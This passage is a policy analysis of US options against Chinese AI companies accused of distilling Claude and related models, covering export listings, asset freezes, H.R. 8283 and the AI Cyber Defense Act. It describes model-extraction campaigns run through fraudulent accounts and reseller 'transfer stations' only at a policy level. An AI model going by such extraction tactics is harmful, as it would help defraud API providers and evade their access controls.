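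Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment for *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically on X that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless".

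Xian is surely right that Moonshot could not have trained K3 from scratch in 15 days. The accusation doesn't require that, however, because a developer can add a teacher's outputs in the last stages of training. Anthropic later counted over 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July, or about 250,000 a day. With Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, 15 days of this traffic comes to:

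250,000 × 15 = 3.75 million exchanges

3.75 million × 10,000 to 25,000 = 37.5 to 94 billion tokens

Only some of the traffic could have gone to Fable, and Moonshot would have needed part of the 15 days for training. But even a tenth of the total would be 4 to 9 billion tokens, about as many as the 6.4 billion DeepSeek reportedly used to fine-tune R1.

The window was probably also longer than Xian implied. Anthropic offered Fable in June until a government order led it to switch the model off for all customers, so July 1 seems to be when access resumed. Moonshot therefore had time to use Fable's outputs, but this doesn't establish that it did or that K3 improved much as a result.

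### How a company gets on the Entity List

The Entity List is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most commercial American goods, software and technology. The End-User Review Committee decides which companies to add. Its members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. An agency proposes a company and supplies the evidence, and the committee can list it by majority vote.

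The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is much lower than the standard of proof in court. The committee can rely on classified intelligence. The company has no right to a hearing beforehand, although it can later ask for removal.

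The Commerce Department then publishes a rule stating which exports to the company need a license and how officials will review applications. Under a strict listing, every export covered by the regulations needs a license, and officials apply a presumption of denial.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that the evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already meets the legal standard for a listing. That seems plausible for Moonshot, given the low threshold and Anthropic's records of its accounts. The accusation of buying restricted chips would probably be an easier basis, since that is a familiar export-control violation, but such a listing would not settle whether distillation alone is sufficient grounds.

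### What listing Moonshot would change

If the Commerce Department listed Moonshot on the strictest terms, the listing would affect the company's access to less advanced chips more than its access to GB300s, which American companies are already barred from selling it. In January 2026, the administration began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, and a listing would replace that policy with a presumption of refusal for Moonshot. The company would also need licenses for ordinary American servers and for commercial software delivered to it. It could still download most open-source software, because the regulations generally exclude software that anyone can get.

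The listing would probably not stop an American developer from selling Moonshot API access to a model, because the model stays on the developer's servers and the Commerce Department has generally treated the use of hosted software as a service rather than an export. An answer that contained controlled technical information might still count as an export. This gap matters little for Claude, because Anthropic already refuses to serve Moonshot and a listing would not stop the fraudulent accounts from working.

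Americans could also keep downloading Kimi K3, because the Entity List restricts what they send to a listed company, not what they receive from it. But an American engineer who found a fault in K3 might need a license to send Moonshot unpublished code to fix it.

Moonshot could try to get around the restrictions through other companies. The risk-intelligence firm Kharon has documented Chinese technology companies creating new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. While the affiliates rule remains suspended, the listing would not automatically cover a new Moonshot subsidiary.

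Zhipu's case is the closest thing to a real test of such listings. The Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025 because it believed Zhipu's AI work was helping to modernize China's military. About a year and a half later, according to Anthropic, Zhipu was collecting Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts. It has also continued to release models. Zhipu might have done better without the listing, but the listing did not end its access to American models.

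### The rule on rented chips

A different export control may affect Moonshot more. In November 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses before Chinese companies can use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centers. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to protect America's lead in AI.

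Moonshot usually goes about six months between major releases. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule may not cut off all of that power, since it concerns large amounts of computing power and the department can grant licenses.

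The rule fills one of the gaps that IAPS identified in NSTM-4. Officials can enforce it without proving that a company distilled anything, which avoids the disputes about evidence. For the same reason, it gives companies little incentive to stop distilling. A Chinese developer would need a license even if it had never opened a fraudulent account or had given up distillation. The rule could make distillation more attractive, because a company with fewer chips has more reason to use methods that need less computing power.

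### The listings that did not happen

In June 2026, Reuters reported that in 2025 an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List. The administration had held off listing them to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the report and notes that committee approval normally leads to a listing.

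The committee approved listing DeepSeek before the February 2026 disclosures, so it could not have relied on them. The public case against DeepSeek at the time was about its alleged support for China's military and intelligence services. The delay therefore tells us little about whether officials consider distillation enough reason to list a company. But it suggests that they would also hesitate to list Moonshot or MiniMax while trade talks were going well, however strong the evidence.

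In November, the Commerce Department listed a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the company that Anthropic accuses of the largest distillation campaign. It also listed six companies linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center business, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The listing had nothing to do with distillation. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users but did not say that they had done so, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

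### Freezing assets under IEEPA

IEEPA gives the president broader powers, which usually take effect in stages. The president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat and issues an executive order describing the conduct to be punished. The Treasury then names the people and companies responsible. Americans must freeze any property they hold that belongs to those named and stop doing business with them.

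The Treasury might be able to use a 2015 executive order on cyberattacks, which covers the misappropriation of economic resources by cyber means for commercial advantage. An article in Just Security favors a new order written for distillation, partly because the 2015 order allows only a full asset freeze. A new order could begin by forbidding American cloud companies to supply listed developers with computing power for training. It could also let the Treasury freeze the assets of individual engineers and of resellers that run fraudulent accounts before sanctioning the AI companies themselves.

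The table compares a strict Entity List entry with a full asset freeze on Moonshot.

| Activity | After an Entity List entry | After a full asset freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot buys H200 chips | Officials would normally refuse a license | Americans could not sell them |
| Moonshot rents chips overseas | The entry would not reach this, but the November rule might | American providers would have to stop; foreign ones could face sanctions if the order allowed it |
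| Moonshot buys API access under its own name | Probably legal | Illegal for an American developer to provide |
| Moonshot uses fraudulent accounts | Little effect | Little direct effect, but the Treasury could sanction resellers |
| Americans pay for Moonshot's API | Generally legal | Illegal |
| Americans download Kimi K3 | Legal | Uncertain |
| Moonshot sets up a subsidiary | Not automatically covered for now | Covered if Moonshot owns at least half |

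Moonshot probably keeps little property in the United States, so most of the harm from a full freeze would come from lost business. American banks could not process its payments, and foreign banks and cloud companies might drop it to avoid problems with the US government. The freeze could hurt Moonshot's sales abroad, but it would not prevent the company from training or selling models in China.

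American users of open-weight models would face the hardest legal questions. A company that has built a product on Kimi K3 may have the model's weights on its own servers and owe Moonshot no money. It is unclear whether using that copy would count as dealing in Moonshot's property, or whether IEEPA's exemption for "informational materials" would protect it. The Treasury could settle this with a general license allowing such use, or it could give companies time to switch models.

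A freeze would also create a risk for the victims of distillation. The Treasury can impose civil penalties for sanctions violations even when a company did not know who it was dealing with. If Moonshot bought Claude's answers through a false account after a freeze, Anthropic would technically have served a sanctioned company. Officials would be unlikely to punish a developer that had been deceived despite taking reasonable precautions, but the risk of a penalty would give every API provider a stronger reason to check its customers.

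### The 2022 law on trade-secret theft

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 requires the president to report to Congress on foreign individuals and companies that knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens the country's security or economy. For each company in the report, the president must impose at least five sanctions from a list that includes export restrictions and asset freezes, unless he waives them.

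The act is stricter than IEEPA on paper, because penalties follow once the president identifies an offender. But an administration that wants to avoid a confrontation can leave a company out of the report.

A model's ordinary answers are unlikely to count as trade secrets, so a case against Moonshot would probably depend on the encrypted reasoning that Anthropic says Moonshot recovered from Claude. Just Security advises against starting with this act because it would mostly duplicate the other measures on weaker legal grounds. IAPS recommends using it and wants Congress to declare that companies responsible for model extraction have engaged in trade-secret theft. Such a declaration would help the government impose sanctions, but it would do so by settling a disputed legal question in the developers' favor.

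### Punishing the fraud and leaving the technique alone

Fedasiuk argues that the government should sanction Chinese developers for industrial-scale fraud and leave distillation itself alone. He writes that every AI company uses the technique and that nobody could enforce a ban, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He adds that models nobody could distill would protect two or three leading American developers at everyone else's expense. Kratsios made a similar distinction in his post about Moonshot, praising legitimate distillation and condemning the covert, large-scale kind.

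This approach makes the evidence easier to assemble. The government would have to show that a company used false identities, stolen payment cards or banned accounts, which developers have records of. It would not have to prove how much the resulting model had improved, which nobody outside the accused company can measure well. The argument that model outputs have no copyright also loses its force, because a person can commit fraud to obtain something that nobody owns. Companies that wanted to avoid sanctions would also know which conduct to stop.

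However, it would leave some extraction unpunished. SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors, and a buyer that opened no accounts could plausibly say it had deceived nobody. A Chinese company that signed up honestly through a Singapore subsidiary and then trained on the answers would have broken a contract but not necessarily committed fraud. Fedasiuk accepts that stopping distillation attacks would slow Chinese progress but not halt it. He points out that Chinese developers do serious research of their own, and he credits DeepSeek R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning.

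Just Security argues for acting soon because a company that distills American models can expect large benefits and almost no penalty, and better technical defenses do not change that unless they stop most of the extraction. The government could start with the Entity List and escalate only if the companies continued. The House bill on model extraction likewise authorizes a freeze without requiring one, so the president could offer not to impose it in exchange for better behavior.

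Such a bargain would depend on being able to tell whether a company had complied. Moonshot could close its own accounts and buy the same answers from a transfer station, and Anthropic might need months to notice. The government would probably have to judge compliance by whether detected traffic fell, which would reward companies for hiding their traffic better.

### Trade talks and retaliation

The best argument for restraint is that China can retaliate in areas that matter more to the United States than distillation. China could do little to American AI developers, which have few sales there to lose, but it has already restricted exports of critical minerals. The United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets, so a dispute over distillation could disrupt factories that have nothing to do with AI.

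NSTM-4 came out during the US-China trade truce, three weeks before President Trump was due in Beijing. The two governments have also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, warned in July that the accusations could damage cooperation on AI. If the dialogue led to agreements on dangerous uses of AI, it might do more for safety than sanctions on Moonshot, but it has not yet produced results to weigh against the disadvantages of delaying sanctions.

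Restraint also has a downside, because threats become less credible each time officials repeat them without acting. Chinese companies can see that more than 100 approved listings have been waiting since 2025. The November measures weaken the argument that the truce rules out any action, since the administration restricted rented chips and listed an Alibaba subsidiary despite it. However, it chose companies in Southeast Asia, which may have seemed less provocative than listing DeepSeek.

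China has consistently denied the accusations, and its warnings have become more specific. In June, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian responded to the report about DeepSeek by accusing Washington of abusing the Entity List. In Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), a Chinese academic called the delay "a positive signal" for US-China relations. After Bessent's threat in July, the Ministry of Commerce said China would take "all necessary measures" against any action that substantially harmed its interests. It also argued that leading Chinese and American models were released too close together for distillation to explain the Chinese ones, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

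The ministry went further on September 9, the day after the joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI. It described distillation as a neutral technique and a normal commercial matter and offered to discuss AI with Washington as an equal. But it promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

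The ministry did not say what the countermeasures would be. One possible model is its export control list, to which it added 10 American companies in June, as Guangming Online's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reported. That decision concerned companies with military links rather than distillation. It bars exporters from sending the companies dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. China could respond to a listing of Moonshot by adding American companies that depend on Chinese materials to the list.

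## Bills in Congress against model extraction

The president and the Commerce Department can already penalize Chinese companies for distillation, but there is no sign that they have done so. The main bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), would require officials to investigate, name the companies responsible and vote on whether to restrict exports to them, while leaving sanctions to the president. A newer bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have a federal standards agency define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance. Neither bill appears to have become law as of early December 2026.

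### How H.R. 8283 defines an attack

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 8283 in the U.S. House of Representatives on April 15, 2026, with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China. The bill protects "closed-source" models, whose American owners keep the parameters private and sell access on their own terms. Claude still counts as closed-source when Anthropic authorizes Amazon to host it. GPT-oss-20b does not count because OpenAI lets anyone download it, although the September advisory lists it among the models Moonshot distilled.

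A "model extraction attack" is the unauthorized extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". To count as an attack, the querying must also get around access controls, use fraudulent credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid training on the outputs. The new model doesn't have to compete with the original. Training that complies with the owner's terms is never an attack, so each developer's contract partly determines what the law covers. For example, if Anthropic tightened its terms, conduct that is lawful today could become an attack without any action by Congress.

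Investigators could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and coordination, their focus on particular capabilities, the use of multiple accounts, and their timing relative to another model's development. Timing alone is weak evidence. Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months, so almost anything its employees ask Claude will coincide with the development of some model. The signs are more convincing together, such as when hundreds of new accounts ask about one narrow skill just before a release.

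### Whom the government could name

The bill directs the government to look for "entities of concern". These include foreign people and companies based in China (including Hong Kong and Macau) or Russia, companies whose ultimate parent is based in either country, and anyone acting under such a company's control. Officials could add other countries from an existing export-control group, mostly countries under US arms embargoes.

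Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) described the draft as directing officials to identify offenders in China and Russia. The bill's text is broader. It also counts as an entity of concern any foreign person or company that attempts an extraction attack, wherever it is based, so a startup in London could qualify by attempting one.

The bill has a separate category for resellers, called "fraudulent account network providers". These are foreign businesses that knowingly provide accounts that entities of concern can use to evade a developer's location restrictions. The bill exempts services that only help people in restricted countries get online for free expression, which would protect many VPN providers.

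This category covers more than distillation. A student in Shanghai is an entity of concern because they are a foreign person located in China, so a transfer station that sells Claude only to such students fits the definition even if nobody trains a model on Claude's answers. However, the category may not cover a reseller that helps a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary get around Anthropic's ownership test, because the definition mentions only location restrictions.

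Parts of the bill might also not apply to independent resellers outside China and Russia. The initial assessment would cover only account providers that are entities of concern, and a Japanese reseller with Japanese owners might not count as one unless it took part in an attack. Later assessments would cover any provider that facilitates an attack, but the power to freeze assets would apply only to entities of concern.

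### The assessment and the public list

Most of the bill consists of duties for federal agencies.

| Provision | Deadline after enactment | What is compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of attackers and account providers | 180 days | Completing it |
| Report to Congress | 210 days, then yearly updates for three years | Submitting it, with a classified annex if needed |
| Guide to best practices | 210 days | Publishing it |
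| Channel for companies' reports | None | Creating it; companies choose whether to use it |
| AI Model Extraction Attackers List | None | Publishing and maintaining it |
| Entity List vote | 210 days | Voting, but not adding anyone |
| Asset freezes under IEEPA | None | Nothing |

The assessment would have to identify attackers and any help they received from governments, describe their methods, and, where possible, count attempted attacks over the previous two calendar years. It would also compare ways of detecting attacks and set out a diplomatic strategy for working with allies.

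Just Security expects this process to produce evidence of how much each Chinese company depends on distillation, which the public record does not yet establish. That evidence would be the most useful result, but the bill requires information only on the "economic and national security consequences" of successful attacks, so officials could comply by repeating developers' counts of exchanges. Congress would get better evidence if it also required an estimate of how much the distilled data improved particular models.

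The bill would let companies report attacks to the Commerce Department confidentially, and the government could not publish their confidential information without permission. Just Security presumes that officials would share information in return, although the bill doesn't require it. The bill also doesn't settle the antitrust doubts that discourage developers from sharing threat information with each other.

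The public list would name people and entities of concern found to have conducted or directed attacks in the past year, and entries could remain for up to five years. If the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026, the assessment would be due on June 29, 2027. Alibaba's and DeepSeek's campaigns of July 2026 would fall within the year before that date, but StepFun's would not if it ended in early 2026, as the September advisory implies. Resellers would not be listed merely for supplying accounts.

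The bill sets no standard of proof for listing someone and gives those listed no procedure for objecting. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to raise the standard of evidence as well as narrow the definition. This matters in practice because the agencies behind the September advisory, which contained errors, could also supply evidence for the list.

### A compulsory vote with a narrow scope

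The End-User Review Committee would have to vote on whether to add certain offenders and their affiliates to the Entity List. An affiliate would be any company in which listed offenders hold a combined stake of at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. Just Security describes this as a way to anticipate evasion through nominally separate companies.

The vote covers only attacks that take place after the government completes its assessment. If the bill were signed on December 31, the vote would be due on July 29, 2027, 30 days after the assessment deadline. The bill doesn't require another vote later or a vote on the campaigns that Anthropic has already reported. The committee could still consider those campaigns under its existing powers.

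H.R. 8283 would force a vote at the committee stage, but that vote might also achieve little. The administration held off listing DeepSeek even after an interagency committee had approved the listing.

The president could also freeze the assets of any entity of concern named in the assessments, including for past attacks. The bill refers to IEEPA for this power but doesn't waive that law's requirement to declare a national emergency, so the president would probably still have to declare one. The bill would then mainly add a public record of offenders, because the president can already impose sanctions through IEEPA. The bill's criminal and civil penalties apply to people who violate the sanctions, for example by doing business with a blocked company.

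### From committee to the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 unanimously on April 22 (CNAS, 2026), voting 43–0 on an amended version (U.S. House of Representatives). The committee also approved several bills on chip exports that day. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported that the bills as a group would face objections from the White House and industry.

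Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the defense authorization act, which Congress passes almost every year and can include measures that might never get their own vote. On June 17, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tougher policy toward China, urged Congress to include H.R. 8283 and four export-control bills in the act. Its announcement listed Senate bill numbers for the other four but not for H.R. 8283, which suggests that H.R. 8283 had no Senate companion at the time.

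Huizenga submitted *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would have added the entire bill to the defense act. This version gave the Commerce Department the assessment and the public list that the April text had assigned to the State Department. That would be simpler to administer, because Commerce already runs the Entity List and would receive the developers' reports under either version.

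The amendment does not appear to have reached a vote in the full House. The House Rules Committee allowed members to offer only the amendments printed in its report. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists the floor amendments, and Huizenga's only one concerns sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain. The House did adopt two AI amendments, but neither would penalize distillation. One, by Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, would have the Pentagon's AI office prioritize tracking Chinese AI capabilities. The other calls for voluntary guidance to protect military AI contractors from espionage.

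The House passed its defense bill on July 22, largely along party lines (Picon, 2026, *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language*). In the Senate, Democrats had voted against opening debate on that chamber's version because of the Iran war and the bill's price, according to a July 15 article posted by Senator Banks's office (2026). The article also reported that senior senators had included three export-control bills in a package of amendments, despite significant opposition from the technology industry. There is no sign that H.R. 8283 was one of them.

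In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's defense bill with a Senate committee's version, and there is no sign that Congress has finished the defense act since. On November 15, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283. Negotiators could still add that bill to the final text of the defense act, or Congress could pass it separately. If neither happens before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters would have to reintroduce the bill.

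### Three cases under the definition

#### A foreign lab with fraudulent accounts

The bill was written for cases like Alibaba's alleged campaign. The company is based in China, Anthropic refuses to serve it, and operators linked to it allegedly used thousands of false accounts. If Anthropic's evidence is right, the false credentials alone would make the campaign an attack under the bill. The government would have to prove that Alibaba extracted Claude's capabilities in order to train or improve a model, but not that its models actually improved.

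Moonshot's alleged relay of its own customers' requests is harder to classify. Moonshot could argue that it relayed the requests to serve those customers and that the exchanges it saved were incidental. Coordinated accounts and retained transcripts would be good evidence against that defense. The volume and content of the requests would be weaker evidence because real customers wrote them. If Moonshot had saved nothing, the relay would still have been deceptive but might not have been an extraction attack.

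#### A university that buys outputs

The bill's assessment covers only foreign offenders, so an American university laboratory would face no penalty under the bill for buying 200,000 of Claude's answers from a data vendor and training a small model on them.

If the university is in Germany or China, the outcome depends on the word "querying" in the definition. The bill first refers to "extracting" a model's capabilities, which could include training on answers that someone else collected, but then requires "such querying" to break one of the listed conditions. Since the university did no querying, the more natural reading is that a passive buyer has not conducted an attack, even in China. A university that wrote the prompts and paid the vendor to run them could still be listed for directing an attack.

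The same gap could protect SenseTime, which Anthropic accuses of buying conversations from data vendors. The vendors might also avoid liability. If they recorded customers' ordinary conversations, they may not have queried Claude in order to train a model, and selling a transcript is not providing access to an account. Congress could close the gap by covering anyone who knowingly buys outputs from an attack, but it would have to decide how much a buyer must know. Otherwise the law could cover researchers who download a public dataset without knowing how it was collected.

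H.R. 8283 has no exemption for academic research. A foreign university that queried Claude directly would be safe if it complied with Anthropic's terms, but a scientific purpose would not excuse a breach. The Center for Data Innovation warns that badly designed laws against distillation could criminalize academic benchmarking, in which researchers test models on a standard set of questions. The bill does not make distillation a crime, and measuring Claude's performance is not by itself an attempt to build another model. But a foreign laboratory that used Claude to grade its own model's answers, and then trained the model on those grades, could be at risk if the terms forbade this.

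#### An American startup that breaks its contract

An American startup that opens an OpenAI account under its own name, pays its bills, and trains a competing model on the answers would meet the definition of a model extraction attack, because OpenAI's terms specifically forbid such training. But the government could not list the startup or freeze its assets under the bill, because the startup is not foreign. OpenAI could close the account or make a contract claim, as it can now.

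If a British startup did the same thing, the bill would treat it as an entity of concern. Treating the British and American companies differently is hard to justify if the aim is to protect developers' property, since OpenAI loses as much in either case. It makes more sense if the aim is national security, but the British company may pose no more of a security threat than the American one. Congress could fix this by penalizing foreign companies only if they used deception or have a connection to China or Russia. That change would also leave fewer cases in which who counts as an attacker depends on a developer's contract.

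The bill is less clear about American subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a "United States person" but doesn't define that term. Under IEEPA sanctions, the term normally includes any company organized under American law, so an Alibaba subsidiary incorporated in Delaware might not qualify as foreign. Officials could still name Alibaba itself if it had directed the extraction.

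### Whether sanctions should be compulsory

Supporters of H.R. 8283 agree that distillation should have more serious consequences, but the bill lets the president decide whether to impose the most severe penalty, sanctions. Just Security defends this discretion, arguing that a president can delay sanctions, make them conditional on a company's conduct, or use them in negotiations. Automatic sanctions would remove these options. A company that expected sanctions whatever it did would also have little reason to close its fraudulent accounts.

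The argument for mandatory sanctions is that presidents may never use an optional power. Just Security acknowledges that US responses to Chinese intellectual property theft have long been disappointing, and the stalled Entity List additions are a recent reason to doubt that optional sanctions would be used. IAPS argues that technical defenses cannot impose the costs needed to change attackers' incentives. FDD Action's letter to Congress supported penalties that make attacks "cost more than they yield".

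A made-up example illustrates that test. Suppose a campaign is worth $50 million to a company, sanctions would cost it $200 million, and the government identifies half of all attackers. If the president sanctions one in five of those identified, the expected penalty is:

0.5 × 0.2 × $200 million = $20 million

That is less than the campaign is worth, so a company that cared only about money would go ahead. If the president had to sanction every attacker the government identified, the expected penalty would be:

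0.5 × $200 million = $100 million

On these assumptions, only compulsory sanctions would deter the campaign. This assumes the government would still identify half of all attackers, which is less likely if naming a company automatically triggers a confrontation with Beijing. H.R. 8283 requires officials to determine which companies, "if any", have attacked American models, so a reluctant administration could name few or none. The compulsory sanctions in the 2022 law on trade-secret theft have the same weakness.

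Compulsory sanctions would also make the problems with the definition and standard of proof more serious. Wrongly naming a company on a public list can damage its reputation, but wrongly freezing its assets could immediately cut it off from American banks and cloud providers. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring sanctions only for repeated, large-scale fraud and by letting the president waive them with a written explanation. H.R. 8283 requires no explanation when the president decides against sanctions, although its yearly reports would let Congress see which companies went unpunished.

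### The cloud industry's objections

According to Just Security, industry groups worry about unintended consequences of the bill, especially the compliance burden on cloud providers. When a company is added to the Entity List, cloud companies, businesses that pass on API requests, and platforms that host models would have to screen their customers more. If Moonshot were added, for example, a provider would have to check its customer records for Moonshot and also investigate affiliates, which may have unrelated names and hidden owners.

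Asset freezes would reach further, into payments, hosting agreements, licenses and possibly the use of Chinese open-weight models. Just Security considers these concerns legitimate but not a reason to reject the bill. It recommends that the Commerce and Treasury departments allow time to end existing arrangements and issue general licenses, which permit a category of transactions without individual applications.

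That reply is reasonable, but it relies on agencies to solve problems the bill leaves open. A small company can't plan around a general license the Treasury has not yet written. Congress could reassure customers by writing a minimum transition period into the bill.

The objection about compliance also applies more strongly to some of the other bills. H.R. 8283 imposes no general duty on cloud companies to identify their customers. Its account-provider category excludes American companies, as well as foreign resellers deceived by a customer, because a provider must act knowingly. The Remote Access Security Act, another of the bills that FDD Action wanted in the defense act, would limit Chinese-affiliated companies' remote use of American computing power and require American providers to run know-your-customer checks. Those checks would be a direct and continuing cost, whereas the costs of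 H.R. 8283 would depend mostly on how many companies the government chose to penalize.

FDD Action also says H.R. 8283 closes a loophole in the chip controls, because Chinese companies can distill American models instead of training their own. This overstates the bill's effect. A company that distills still has to train the student model, and the bill does not directly stop it from collecting outputs. The bill might deter some campaigns if companies believe sanctions will follow. In testimony to a Senate committee on the day the House panel approved the bill, Toner (2026) warned against making policy as if Chinese progress depended solely on theft.

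### The AI Cyber Defense Act

The second House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, contains no comparable sanctions. Harrigan and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, announced it in October 2026. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

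NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models. It could consult researchers and address purchased outputs or grading explicitly. It could also revise its guidance when collectors changed their methods, without waiting for Congress to amend a law. But agencies and courts would not have to use NIST's definition under H.R. 8283, so the government could end up with two definitions of roughly the same conduct.

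The AI Cyber Defense Act defines entities of concern as foreign people and organizations that are based in the four countries or work under the direction of a company there. NIST's director could also designate others. The bill would therefore not cover the British startup unless the director designated it, and the American startup would not count as foreign. A Chinese university that bought model outputs would be an entity of concern, but whether its training counted as an attack would depend on NIST's definition.

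Harrigan makes an economic argument for the bill. He told Johnson that Chinese developers can stay six to 12 months behind American companies for 5 to 10 percent of the spending, then invest heavily if the American market falters. If true, this would be a serious problem for American investors, but the claim holds only if distillation can replace most of the other work of building a competitive model. Standards would affect this strategy only if they made distillation harder or more expensive.

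The standards would probably help smaller API providers and aggregators more than Anthropic or Google, which already have teams working on detection. A small provider could use them to choose usage limits, recognize coordinated accounts, and decide what records to keep. The standards would have no effect on a transfer station that wants distillers as customers.

Two think tanks have recommended similar work. The Center for Data Innovation called for NIST standards on detection, abusive API use and tracing attacks to those responsible. IAPS proposed sanctions and a defense framework led by NIST. H.R. 8283 would also have the Commerce Department publish best practices, so if both bills pass without being coordinated, the department could produce two overlapping guides.

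The AI Cyber Defense Act would also create a roundtable of government and industry experts to develop voluntary standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure. A separate September bill of the same name, from New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would fund a $100 million pilot program giving operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced AI models (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*).

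### Related legislation in the Senate

No Senate bill appears to have the same list and penalties as H.R. 8283. The closest measure is a bill to protect companies that coordinate on AI security, backed by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Whitesides and Bob Latta, according to Whitesides's office. It covers information shared through groups like the Frontier Model Forum. It also covers agreements to delay or limit the release of high-risk models, if the companies give written notice first.

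In June, Latta had proposed a U.S. House amendment to a defense bill that would have given companies antitrust protection for sharing AI security information. The amendment would have denied that protection to companies that the attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission found to be acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition.

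## Limits on using Chinese models built by distillation

H.R. 8283 and the AI Cyber Defense Act target companies that distill American models, but neither directly forbids American businesses from using the resulting models. Other measures restrict who may buy or run a finished model, which shrinks its developer's market.

Most of these measures apply to a model because a Chinese company made it or because officials consider it insecure. None of the measures in the table depends on whether the developer used distillation.

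| Measure | What brings a model under it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order | DeepSeek made it, or the product builds on DeepSeek | In force for federal civilian agencies |
| State device bans | It is DeepSeek's | Texas, New York and Virginia acted in early 2025 |
| No Adversarial AI Act | It comes from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Introduced in June 2025, with no sign of passage |
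| Public disclosure by companies | It comes from China | Under discussion in the administration |
| Bar on use in federal contracts and critical infrastructure | It comes from China | Recommended by two House committee chairmen |
| General ban | It comes from China | Debated, not adopted |

Origin is much easier to establish than distillation, because an agency can usually find out who released a model but can't tell from the model how much of its ability came from Claude. However, a rule based on origin gives Chinese developers no reason to stop distilling, since a developer that had never sent Anthropic a prompt would lose the same customers as Moonshot. The rule also wouldn't apply to a French startup that used thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill Claude.

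Congress could instead bar agencies from buying models from anyone on the public list that H.R. 8283 would create. That would give companies a reason to stop distilling, but the bill sets no standard of proof for the list. For now, the closest thing to a limit triggered by distillation is Bessent's threat of sanctions, since an asset freeze could make it illegal to do business with the developer.

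### Bans on government use

On October 20, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security published an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they already had, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). DeepSeek had released a new model a couple of days earlier (Chen, *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, 2026), but the timing was probably a coincidence, because the order is dated July 24.

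The DeepSeek order is based on a 2018 law on the security of federal suppliers, under which a council of officials reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defense agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). The order doesn't cover national security systems, but Congress had already passed a law in December 2025 aimed at DeepSeek's use in intelligence agencies' systems.

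Homeland Security cited data and security risks. DeepSeek's app collects personal information about users, and the company keeps its servers in China, where the government has broad authority to access private companies' infrastructure. The department also warned that the models might contain malware or other weaknesses. The order predates the September advisory on distillation.

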